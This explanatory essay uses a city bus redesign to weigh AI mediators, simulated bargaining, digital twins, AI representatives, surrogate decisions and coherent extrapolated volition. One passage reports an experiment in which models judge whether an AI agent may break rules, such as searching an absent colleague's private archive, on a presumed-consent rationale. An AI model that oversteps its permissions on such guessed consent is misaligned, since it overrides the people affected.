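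Unequal power is a more serious problem for the proposal. If line A's riders have lawyers and line C's riders work night shifts, a negotiated standard may merely reflect which group could hold out longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this, and say that fair agreement needs political and economic institutions that don't yet exist for most AI systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents might themselves judge whether an agreement is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that enforce it. It also asks how anyone could assess the integrity of an AI negotiator. Until someone can, a person from line C needs to be able to reject what an AI agent agrees to on the line's behalf.

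Minimal standards are the most useful of the replies for the council because the council can combine them with an ordinary vote. A limit on losses rules out Plan 1, unless the city finds the money to compensate line C. The riders can then vote on the remaining plans, and Plan 2 would beat Plan 3 by 6,000 to 4,000. Plan 2 also has the larger total and leaves the smaller complaint, while Plan 3 has the larger Nash product. The council could reasonably choose either plan, and both would leave line C's riders better off than they are now.

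## Asking a sample, or a model, instead of everyone

If each of the 10,000 riders spends half an hour reading about Plan 2 and Plan 3 before voting, the vote takes 5,000 hours, about what three full-time employees work in a year. That is reasonable for a new bus network, since Plan 2 would save the riders 667 hours a day and make up that time in about eight days. But the same AI system can also propose moving a stop or retiming a late bus, and can draft many such plans a day. If it drafted 20 a day and the riders voted on all of them, each rider would have to read for ten hours a day.

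Consultation can also take years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Everyone affected could comment over many rounds, and doctors and patient groups praised the resulting ten-variable formula.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes the problem as a trilemma. A decision process should treat people equally, include as many of them as possible and get them to think the matter through, but it is hard to do all three. Mass votes involve little careful thought. Online forums are open to everyone, but organised groups can dominate them. Small groups that deliberate as equals leave nearly everyone out.

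### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a small group of this kind. The organiser draws names by lot and usually adjusts the draw so the group resembles the population in age, district and so on. Experts and interested parties brief the members and answer their questions. The members then discuss the issue with trained facilitators and vote or write recommendations. If 50 riders met for two eight-hour days, they would spend 800 hours in total, less than a sixth of the time needed to ask everyone.

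Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *Position* that assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Members learn a lot about the issue and change their views in response to evidence. People are also more willing to accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. But the other 9,950 riders haven't heard the evidence, so whether they accept the verdict depends on how much they trust the 50 members who have.

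An assembly can also help shape a plan, rather than only approve or reject a finished one. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, wants citizens to help write proposals, and complains that most AI platforms for public participation offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". An AI planner could make this much easier. The assembly could set a limit on losses in the morning and examine a revised network in the afternoon, whereas the revision would once have taken the transport authority's staff weeks.

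### Who ends up in the room

Random samples are good at measuring majorities. If 90% of riders favour Plan 1, a random group of 50 will usually contain between 41 and 49 who favour it. It will also contain about five riders from line C, and the chance that it contains none is only 0.5%.

A random sample can easily miss smaller groups. Suppose the new timetable would make 100 of the 10,000 riders late for the hospital's morning shift. The chance that a random assembly of 50 includes none of them is about 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%, and the chance that it includes exactly one, who would have to make the case alone, is 31%. The assembly would need about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

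Reserving seats would cost the city less. It could give line C ten of the 50 seats, twice the line's proportional share, and keep two of those for hospital workers. If that seems unfair in the final vote, the city could weight each member's vote by the number of riders she represents, which is 100 for a member from line C and 225 for the others. Line C would then have extra voice only in the discussion. But the city can reserve seats only for groups it knows about, so the invitation should ask riders why they travel when they do.

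Low turnout can make an assembly unrepresentative even when the invitations are random. Suppose the city invites 1,000 riders at random, and 6% of those from line A accept, 4% from line B and 2% from line C, where many people work nights. The assembly then has 36 members from line A, 12 from line B and only two from line C. Paying members and arranging childcare would help, and the city can keep drawing names until each line has its share.

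An open meeting could be biased in either direction. Angry riders from line C might fill the hall, or they might all be at work. Enríquez and colleagues observe that town halls favour people with time, confidence and skill at speaking, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and people who aren't fluent in the language.

Even a representative group can be wasting its time if the decision is already final. Public comment periods let thousands of people write in, but Enríquez and colleagues point out that the writers rarely respond to one another and that agencies struggle to learn much from many near-identical comments. Ovadya and colleagues add that an organisation has to be able to commit to the outcome and build it into its operations. For the buses, the city would have to say before the assembly meets which recommendations it will adopt.

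They also warn against giving binding power to a process that isn't good enough. If low turnout left only two members from line C, a binding verdict would make the mistake harder to correct.

### AI mediators

Language models can also help real people to deliberate faster. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). A small group works through a question with it in about 15 minutes:

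1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts several group statements, perhaps 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs, and shows the group the best ones.
5. People rank these and criticise the winner. The system then writes new drafts, and the group ranks again.

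The third and fourth steps simulate an election. Tessler and colleagues report that this election contributes more than the drafting does to how strongly groups endorse the result. The real participants then read the statement, so they can reject it within minutes if the prediction was wrong.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than that.

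The same paper reports an objection from a critic, Volpe, that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. The objection matters in practice because people can often agree on a statement by making it vague. Every rider could endorse "the network should serve the whole city", and the council still wouldn't know whether to adopt Plan 1. A mediator would be more useful if it looked for conditions a plan must meet, such as a limit on losses.

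Even with mediation, everybody has to read, write and come back for the next round, so 20 plans a day would still be far too many.

### Choosing how much to ask

Levine and colleagues, who defend cheaper substitutes for real negotiation, call their approach resource-rational contractualism. It uses three broad methods:

- In actual bargaining, people meet and negotiate, as in a legislature or a citizens' assembly.
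- In simulated bargaining, an AI system models the interests of each party and works out what they would accept.
- With stored rules, the system applies the result of earlier bargaining, such as "leave school services alone".

With any of these, the parties may settle a single case, a general rule, or how much weight to give each person's welfare. Another option is to ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. If every redesign took 25 minutes from an outlying line to speed up the centre, people at the edge of the city would lose each time.

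The system should choose the method m that maximises

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement that method m leads to, the product of the gains Δuᵢ is the Nash product, and C measures the time, computing and other resources the method uses. We take the expected value, E, because nobody knows the gains exactly. A method with a high C is worth using if what it reveals about people's interests improves the outcome by more than C.

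The formula is hard to use literally because the product and the cost are in different units. With 10,000 riders, measuring time in seconds instead of minutes would multiply the cost by 60 but the product by 60¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so every cost would look trivial. Levine and colleagues offer it as only one way to express their idea, and a simpler version counts everything in hours. In the invented figures below, each total is the hours spent on the method plus the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the hours riders would lose from that choice.

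| Method | Hours spent | Chance of a wrong choice | Moving a stop (mistake costs 100 hours) | Retiming a line (2,000) | Merging two lines (20,000) | New network (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | 0 | 30% | **30** | 600 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Simulated bargaining | 20 | 20% | 40 | **420** | 4,020 | 20,020 |
| Assembly of 50 | 800 | 10% | 810 | 1,000 | **2,800** | 10,800 |
| Asking everyone | 5,000 | 5% | 5,005 | 5,100 | 6,000 | **10,000** |

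Each method is best for one of the decisions. The totals ignore who would be harmed by a mistake, which is a reason to use a more expensive method when most of the harm would fall on one group. They also depend heavily on the guessed error rates. If simulated bargaining were wrong 40% of the time, it would never be the best choice, because a stored rule would be cheaper and more accurate.

### Testing simulated bargaining

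Levine and colleagues tested simulated bargaining on 240 short cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a rule. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule benefits everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one, the agent could save a product launch by retrieving a single work email from the personal archive of an absent colleague, Chloe. A successful launch would bring the team, including Chloe, $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. In the 120 easy cases, the rule gives the right answer. For example, an assistant should not open a colleague's confidential file of patients' genetic data to save its director about 15 minutes.

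They gave the cases to four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with four kinds of prompt. They measured effort in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces and its provider charges for.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect on easy cases, noticeably lower on hard ones | Very few |
| Find the obvious rules and apply them | Nearly perfect on easy cases, low on hard ones | Few |
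| Simulate what the parties would agree to | Nearly perfect on both | Most |
| First choose between rules and simulation | High on easy cases, and generally good on hard ones | In between |

Models given the last prompt mostly used rules in the easy cases and simulated bargaining more often in the hard ones, as Levine and colleagues had hoped. The prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

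The near-perfect scores for simulated bargaining are much less impressive than they look, because Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, based on what produced mutual benefit. For simulated bargaining, they also prompted the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights, which practically told the models how their answers would be marked. The correct answer was also to break the rule in every hard case and to keep it in every easy one.

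The experiment therefore shows that models can apply a standard they are given and save effort on simple cases, but not that they can predict what people would agree to. In the simulated negotiation, DeepSeek R1 wrote that Chloe "would likely consent" to the search of her archive. Many people in her position probably would, but some would be furious, and the researchers didn't ask any of them. The researchers acknowledge that future tests need a wider range of cases that better represent what agents encounter.

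### Predicting particular people

Better evidence comes from studies that compare a model's predictions with real people's answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) then answered survey questions as each participant, without having seen that person's answers to them. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again.

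| Source of the prediction | Share of answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given interviews and surveys, the model came fairly close to matching people's answers as consistently as people match their own, but with demographic details alone it did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Asking a chatbot to respond as "a 45-year-old woman who rides line C" would therefore tell the manager very little about any particular woman on line C. The demographic simulations agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the people they were supposed to represent (61%).

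A model can also be accurate overall but wrong about the people who matter most. If it predicted that every rider would approve Plan 1, it would be right 90% of the time but wrong about everyone on line C. Even the best-informed simulations in the study had a milder version of this problem. Their answers varied 87% as much as people's real answers, compared with 70% for the demographic simulations, so unusual opinions were still too rare.

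The extra information didn't help with the economic games, in which people's choices affected real payments. None of the prompted simulations predicted individual choices better than the group average did. A decision about a plan that takes 25 minutes a day from someone may be closer to these games than to a survey. But nobody needs a detailed personality model to guess that she will dislike the plan, and a model can't supply facts it wasn't given, such as when her shift starts.

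Interviewing all 10,000 riders for two hours each would take 20,000 hours, four times as long as the half-hour vote. But the city could reuse the interviews for later plans, and they could be shorter. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviews of 24 minutes, a fifth of the original length, would take 4,000 hours in total.

Other studies give reason for caution about these results. A digital twin is a model that uses a person's real answers to predict their other answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large set of studies in which twins did only marginally better than generic AI personas. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 2,058 Americans, each of whom had answered about 500 questions. The twins were right about 72% of the time, close to the figure from Park and colleagues. But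 the paper also reviews another benchmark, on which giving a chatbot a persona didn't improve its predictions of individuals. Training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant also seems to make its behaviour less like people's.

Predicting groups is easier, since errors about individuals can cancel out. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) needs no interviews. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographics. Always predicting no difference would score 50%. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, its estimates of how a group's answers were distributed were off by about 4.5 percentage points, only about one point better than assuming that the group answered like the whole country (5.6 points). This accuracy may be enough for a first guess about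 which line will object, but not for deciding a close vote.

### AI representatives

A representative has to take part in a decision as well as answer questions. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that an AI representative needn't use the same words as the person it stands for, as long as it leads to an equally good outcome for her. If one rider would have said that Plan 1 makes her late for work and her representative says that 25 minutes is too much, the difference doesn't matter if either complaint gets the plan changed. They measure the gap as

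max L(E[Q(ω)] with the real people, E[Q(ω)] with the representatives),

where ω is the outcome, Q is how good it is for each participant, and L measures how far apart the two expected values are. The maximum covers all the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. A small gap means that the representatives are good substitutes.

Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five with an AI mediator. Each person had written an opinion and then a critique of the mediator's draft statement. The researchers trained models to write the critique from the opinion, and had the mediator revise its draft using the model's critique instead of the person's. Statements revised with the trained models' critiques scored about as well as those based on real critiques, while those revised with untrained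 models' critiques scored clearly worse.

The people had already given their opinions on the question, so the models only had to predict their next comment. Jarrett and colleagues also used another model to score the results instead of asking the participants whether they approved. The researchers acknowledge that the final test of a representative is whether people endorse it.

Judging representatives by outcomes can also make a bad one look good. The mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one person's critique usually changed little. A rider who will be outvoted gets the same result whether her representative argues well or says nothing. The paper's definition guards against this by considering other decision procedures, but the experiment used only one. In one example, a participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained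 model, standing in for her, only agreed with the draft, while the larger one mentioned the risk.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents represent people who have signed up. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes about her views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for her and rank proposed group statements. The user can correct or withdraw anything it has written, and a weekly email shows her the contribution most likely to misrepresent her. A model chooses that contribution by comparing the agent's actions with its notes, so it can't detect a view that the notes omit.

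By the time of the report, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an agent misrepresented its user. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model's view of a topic was replacing the agent's information about its user. If 1,000 agents represented line C in this way, the council might be hearing the same opinion repeated 1,000 times.

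### When a prediction is all there is

If a model could predict every rider's answer perfectly, the manager could use it to find out that riders on line C object to Plan 1, and it would catch errors as well as a vote would. But it wouldn't give her anyone's permission. A surgeon who knows that his patient would agree to an operation must still ask for her consent if she is awake, because the decision is hers.

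Models also tend to predict the opinions people hold before discussing a plan. A rider on line A might support Plan 1 until she hears from a nurse on line C. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people deliberate but not to reach conclusions for them, because people change their minds and come to understand one another only by taking part. Jarrett and colleagues say they built their representatives for simulation and don't recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

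Predictions are also easy to manipulate. If a simulated vote has a 20% chance of approving a plan, a manager who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one approval to show the council. Someone other than the manager should choose the model and the question, and should publish every run.

The main reply is that most people affected by a plan currently have no say in it. Low and colleagues argue that agents can represent a person in decisions she would otherwise have missed. This is a good argument when the city is changing 20 minor details a day, because it will never hold a vote on each one. It doesn't apply to Plan 1, for which the city could hold an assembly. If predictions are easy to get, the city could also skip consultations it would otherwise have held, which would leave people with less of a say.

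It also matters whether the person chose her representative. If a rider sets up an agent, knows what it is doing and can overrule it, she has given it a kind of standing permission. Its approval then carries some of her authority, though less if she never checks its answers. A simulation that the manager builds from ticket records has none of her authority, however accurate it is.

Simulations are more useful for finding objections than for granting approval. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explores this kind of use by having simulated adults of different skill levels evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. The transport authority could similarly ask simulated riders what is wrong with each draft, then check any serious complaint with real riders. A false alarm might take ten hours of riders' time, if the city asks 20 people for half an hour each, while a false approval could do far more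 harm to line C. Because models tend to miss unusual opinions, the city should also ask real riders each month about a few plans that drew no simulated complaints.

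## Parties who cannot be asked

If the city simulates the riders on line C, it can still check the result with them. Other parties to Plan 1 could never answer. A woman with advanced dementia takes line C to a day centre, and a three-year-old takes it to nursery. The plan will shape the city for people born decades from now, and its new depot would cover a meadow where hares live. Somebody has to decide for these parties, and the right way to do so depends on why they can't be asked.

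| Party | What blocks endorsement | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who has lost capacity | She can no longer weigh up the plan | Her earlier instructions, or a surrogate's judgement |
| Young child | She has never had settled views on such matters | Her best interests, plus any view she can express |
| Person not yet born | She doesn't exist, and the plan may affect whether she ever does | A representative of whoever lives there later, or minimum standards |
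| Animal | It can't understand a plan | Its welfare, judged partly from its behaviour |
| AI system | Nobody knows whether it has interests, and its training shapes its answers | Research and precaution |

### Adults who have lost capacity

Medicine has the most experience with this problem. The American Bar Foundation (2019) reports that seven in ten Americans over 60 who need medical decisions in their final days are unable to make them. Some have written an advance directive, which sets out the treatment they would want, but most people never write one. Without a directive, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for the patient.

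Surrogates can follow two standards. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made if she were still able to. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient's welfare. The two can conflict. Suppose the woman on line C always put other people first and would have accepted a longer journey for the good of the city, but long bus rides now frighten her. Her daughter would accept Plan 1 under substituted judgement and object to it under best interests.

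For adults, substituted judgement normally takes priority because it respects the choices they made when they were able to. It does so only to the extent that the surrogate knows what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers, correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

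Later findings are mostly similar. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which couples who had planned for the end of life were no better at reporting each other's wishes. The evidence on whether discussion helps is mixed, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which surrogates' median accuracy was 71%. In two of them, surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences with her or heard her talk about her values.

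Even a high score may show little knowledge of the patient. In a study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the time whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so someone who said yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The study used a statistic called kappa to allow for this:

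κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The surrogates also predicted yes 195 times, so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and κ is only 0.18. On whether the patient would join one type of clinical trial, where opinions were more divided, κ was −0.02, no better than chance.

Surrogates may also be trying to do something other than predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates want to respect their partners' wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. It suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk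 each partner would accept.

### Predicting a patient's wishes without her family

A simple rule can predict a patient's treatment wishes as accurately as surrogates do. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested one based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. These cases were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

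*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time, and even the one that used only demographic data predicted people's wishes more accurately than their partners did.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious tool, a language model trained on what the patient herself has written and said. They want it to support surrogates, partly to relieve relatives of the fear of guessing wrong. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's messages show what she wanted, the family can read them directly, and if they don't, the model's answer will reflect what similar people want while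 appearing specific to her. This is a strong objection to treating the model's answer as the patient's own, but a weaker one to using a program to search 20 years of messages and show her daughter the relevant ones.

Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would want cannot be fully checked. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient may never recover, and if she does, her illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore have to test predictions on healthy people answering hypothetical questions. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this kind of research to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and criticizes the research for ignoring how surrogates actually decide.

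Accuracy is only one reason to ask the family. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard et al. interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictive tools. But the surrogates wanted to decide for themselves how to use the tools, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

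If the transport manager asks the daughter whether her mother would have approved Plan 1, the manager should treat the answer as an informed guess. She will learn more by asking what happens to the mother on a long journey now, because the daughter has seen that herself.

### Children

Substituted judgement doesn't work for a three-year-old because she has never been competent, so she has no earlier competent wishes to follow. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide young patients into three groups. Children with little or no ability to decide should receive what is in their best interests. Parents normally judge what that is, but they may not choose something likely to cause serious harm. Children with full capacity should generally decide for themselves, as adults do. Most children are somewhere in between. Adults should involve them and give weight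 to their views, but may sometimes overrule them.

The case for overruling a child is stronger if the decision is complicated, dangerous or irreversible, and weaker if doctors would have to restrain her repeatedly to treat her. For a bus network, this suggests asking a 12-year-old about her journey to school and taking her answer seriously, without giving her a veto.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a reliable prediction that a child will grow up to be glad she was treated would be a reason to override her refusal, though not a decisive one, because some philosophers hold that young people have a right to make choices they will regret. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant and later changed her mind. At 18 she said she was glad she had changed it.

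A decision can also create the preferences that later seem to justify it. A girl who grows up with a good bus service may come to love city life, but if she grows up without one, she may learn to drive and never wish for a bus. She might endorse whichever plan she grew up with, so predicting her approval as an adult wouldn't help the manager choose between them. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predicted future preferences can inform a judgement about a child's best interests but can't replace the child's consent.

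### People not yet born

The difficulty is deeper with people who don't yet exist, because a plan can affect which people will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem and made it famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the city saves money by building the new depot over old chemical tanks, which will leak in 2150 and shorten the lives of people nearby, though their lives will still be well worth living.

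1. Who comes into existence depends on when their parents conceive. A month's delay would almost certainly produce a different child.
2. A new bus network changes whom people meet and when they get home. After several generations, hardly anyone in the city would also have existed under the old network.
3. A woman whom the leak harms in 2150 would therefore never have existed if the city had rejected the plan.
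4. Since her life is worth living, she can't say that the plan left her worse off.
5. If a plan wrongs only people it leaves worse off, this one doesn't wrong her.

Most people find the conclusion hard to believe, and philosophers disagree about where the argument fails. Parfit suggested comparing outcomes without requiring the same people to be in both. If two plans lead to equally large populations, the one whose people have worse lives is worse, even if it is worse for nobody in particular. This covers the tanks, but not plans that lead to populations of different sizes. Other philosophers reject the fifth step because they think poisoning someone violates her rights even if she owes her existence to the same decision.

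The problem undermines two of the methods that worked for living riders. The Nash product needs a baseline for each person, and someone who wouldn't exist without the plan has none. Hypothetical endorsement is also too easy to get if it rests on self-interest, since nearly every plan would win the approval of the people it brings into existence. The woman in 2150 could be glad to be alive and still judge that the city had no right to build over the tanks. A representative should therefore ask what the city owes to whoever lives there in 2150, instead of guessing whether particular people will be grateful.

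Much of this difficulty disappears in practice for people who will soon be born, because the city knows there will be three-year-olds in 2035 and roughly what they will need, whoever they turn out to be.

### Speaking for the future

Some countries have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament had a commissioner from 2001 to 2006 who could examine bills and ask for time to assess them. The parliament didn't appoint a successor. Hungary elected a parliamentary commissioner in 2008 and merged the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012.

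Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations they must respond to, but can't block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019. The First Minister cited the road's cost and environmental impact, so it's hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered.

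Offices that represent future generations have only as much power as living voters and politicians allow. The people they represent cannot correct them, so a commissioner might present her own opinions as the wishes of the unborn. Powers to demand information and a public reply are easier to justify than a veto, because they are useful even if she misjudges what future people will want.

In future design, a Japanese research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to found, ordinary participants do the job. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues had groups of three play a game in sequence, with each group standing for a generation. A group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to share among its members. Taking the larger amount lowered both options by 900 yen for the next group. Five groups would earn 9,000 yen in total if they all took the larger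 amount, and 13,500 yen if they all took the smaller one.

In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of future generations. Participants chose the sustainable option 60% of the time when such a person was present, and 28% of the time otherwise. That is a large effect for such a small change, but the instruction may also have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. The next generation in the game were real people who would exist whatever the group chose, and who plainly wanted more money. A representative of the city in 2150 would have to speak for people whose existence might depend on the plan and whose wishes are much less clear.

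Saijo and others have also tried the idea in real planning. In the town of Yahaba in 2015, some residents imagined themselves living in 2060 and then negotiated with residents who spoke for the present. The transport authority could do the same with two or three members of its assembly. They might ask questions that nobody else has a reason to ask, such as what is under the depot site.

### Animals and AI systems

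Lagerspetz's version of the all-affected principle gives only competent adults a right to take part. That is a sensible limit on who votes, but it doesn't mean everyone else's interests count for nothing. If suffering matters, the hares in the meadow have a claim to be considered, even though they can't make it themselves.

Of the two surrogate standards, only best interests can apply to an animal, because an animal has never had considered views about plans. People can misjudge an animal's interests, but its behaviour sometimes shows the mistake. In 1965 a British government committee recommended that cages for hens have floors of heavy mesh instead of thin wire, because it thought thin wire was less comfortable. When Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the thin wire. Such tests show which of the available options an animal prefers, but not what would be good for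 it over its lifetime.

The case for counting AI systems is much less certain. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or capable of sophisticated agency, and so have interests that matter morally. They don't claim that any system already has such interests, but they recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies.

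Unlike a hare, the planning system could tell the manager whether it endorsed Plan 1. But its developer could have trained it to say yes, and could run a million copies that all said the same. Its answer is therefore poor evidence of an interest, and giving each copy a vote would in practice give the developer a million votes.

### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

The most ambitious form of hypothetical endorsement is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity.

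Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where those wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives avoiding extinction as an example of something nearly everyone would want, and notes that nobody needs a superintelligence to settle the best pizza topping. It adds that CEV is far too difficult to be a good goal for the first such system.

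Agreement here depends on how clear and strong people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A confused, mild preference held by 60% of people might be outweighed by a clear, strong one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it.

Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat each other this way. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept Fred's answer, because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". A manager therefore can't appeal to CEV to override the riders on line C, who can speak for themselves.

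### Whose wishes to start from

The extrapolation has to begin with somebody's wishes, and Yudkowsky chose those of all living humans. His main reason for not choosing a smaller group was that programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system. He imagined advising terrorists who were building a superintelligence and feared making a mistake. Neither side could expect the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to include everyone.

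Arbital gives three replies to people who want a larger group, one that includes other mammals, for instance:

- If humans ought to give animals a say, their extrapolated wishes will discover this and do so. Including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent.
- Animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and humans might regret having included them.
- Animals aren't supporting the project and can't withdraw their support, so leaving them out won't start a fight.

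Arbital concedes that the first two replies would equally justify including only the people who built the system. If the builders ought to care about everyone else, extrapolating their wishes would reveal that too. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third reply, which is more about power than fairness.

It also fits badly with the decision to include young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't withdraw their support either. Arbital gives four reasons for including them: ignoring living people because they are powerless would be unkind, they will be present in the future the system shapes, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons seem to apply to many animals as well. Infants may gain little from inclusion. Yudkowsky doubted that a baby's wishes, extrapolated alone, would even lead it to become an ordinary adult, and expected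 the majority's wishes to protect it.

Arbital leaves out the dead mainly for simplicity, adding that the living can choose to include them later. But "all living humans" isn't the only simple boundary. *CEV*, an online critique of the proposal, calls the choice arbitrary and asks why it should exclude animals, the dead and people who might have been born. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry imagines five people who each defend a different rule:

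- equal weight for every living person
- equal weight for every creature whose wishes the system could extrapolate
- weight according to a person's present influence
- equal weight for every human who has ever lived
- weight for the people of future generations

The reader doubts that any of these is the obvious point of agreement. He adds that equal weight is an odd choice if the aim is to avoid conflict, because it greatly reduces the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

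Yudkowsky argues that those left out would still have protectors. Most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly objected could prevent it. This may well be true, but it makes the animals' safety depend on how much humans care about them. Critics fear suffering on an enormous scale if humans don't care enough.

Arbital considers a case where the defence fails. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial beings as slaves. The beings would have no vote, and the majority would have so much to gain that the minority could not stop them. Arbital's tentative remedy is to extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors separately and let them approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the system tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard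 others if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the system shuts down. The remedy might save the artificial beings, but only by giving a veto to the people who built the system. Yudkowsky had wanted those people to have no more say than anyone else.

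## Endorsement after the plan has been carried out

Some people who can't be asked about a plan in advance can judge it later, such as an unconscious patient who wakes up the next day or a child who grows up. Organisations also sometimes act first when they could have asked, because it is quicker or because they expect a better answer once the plan is running.

### Reasons to act first

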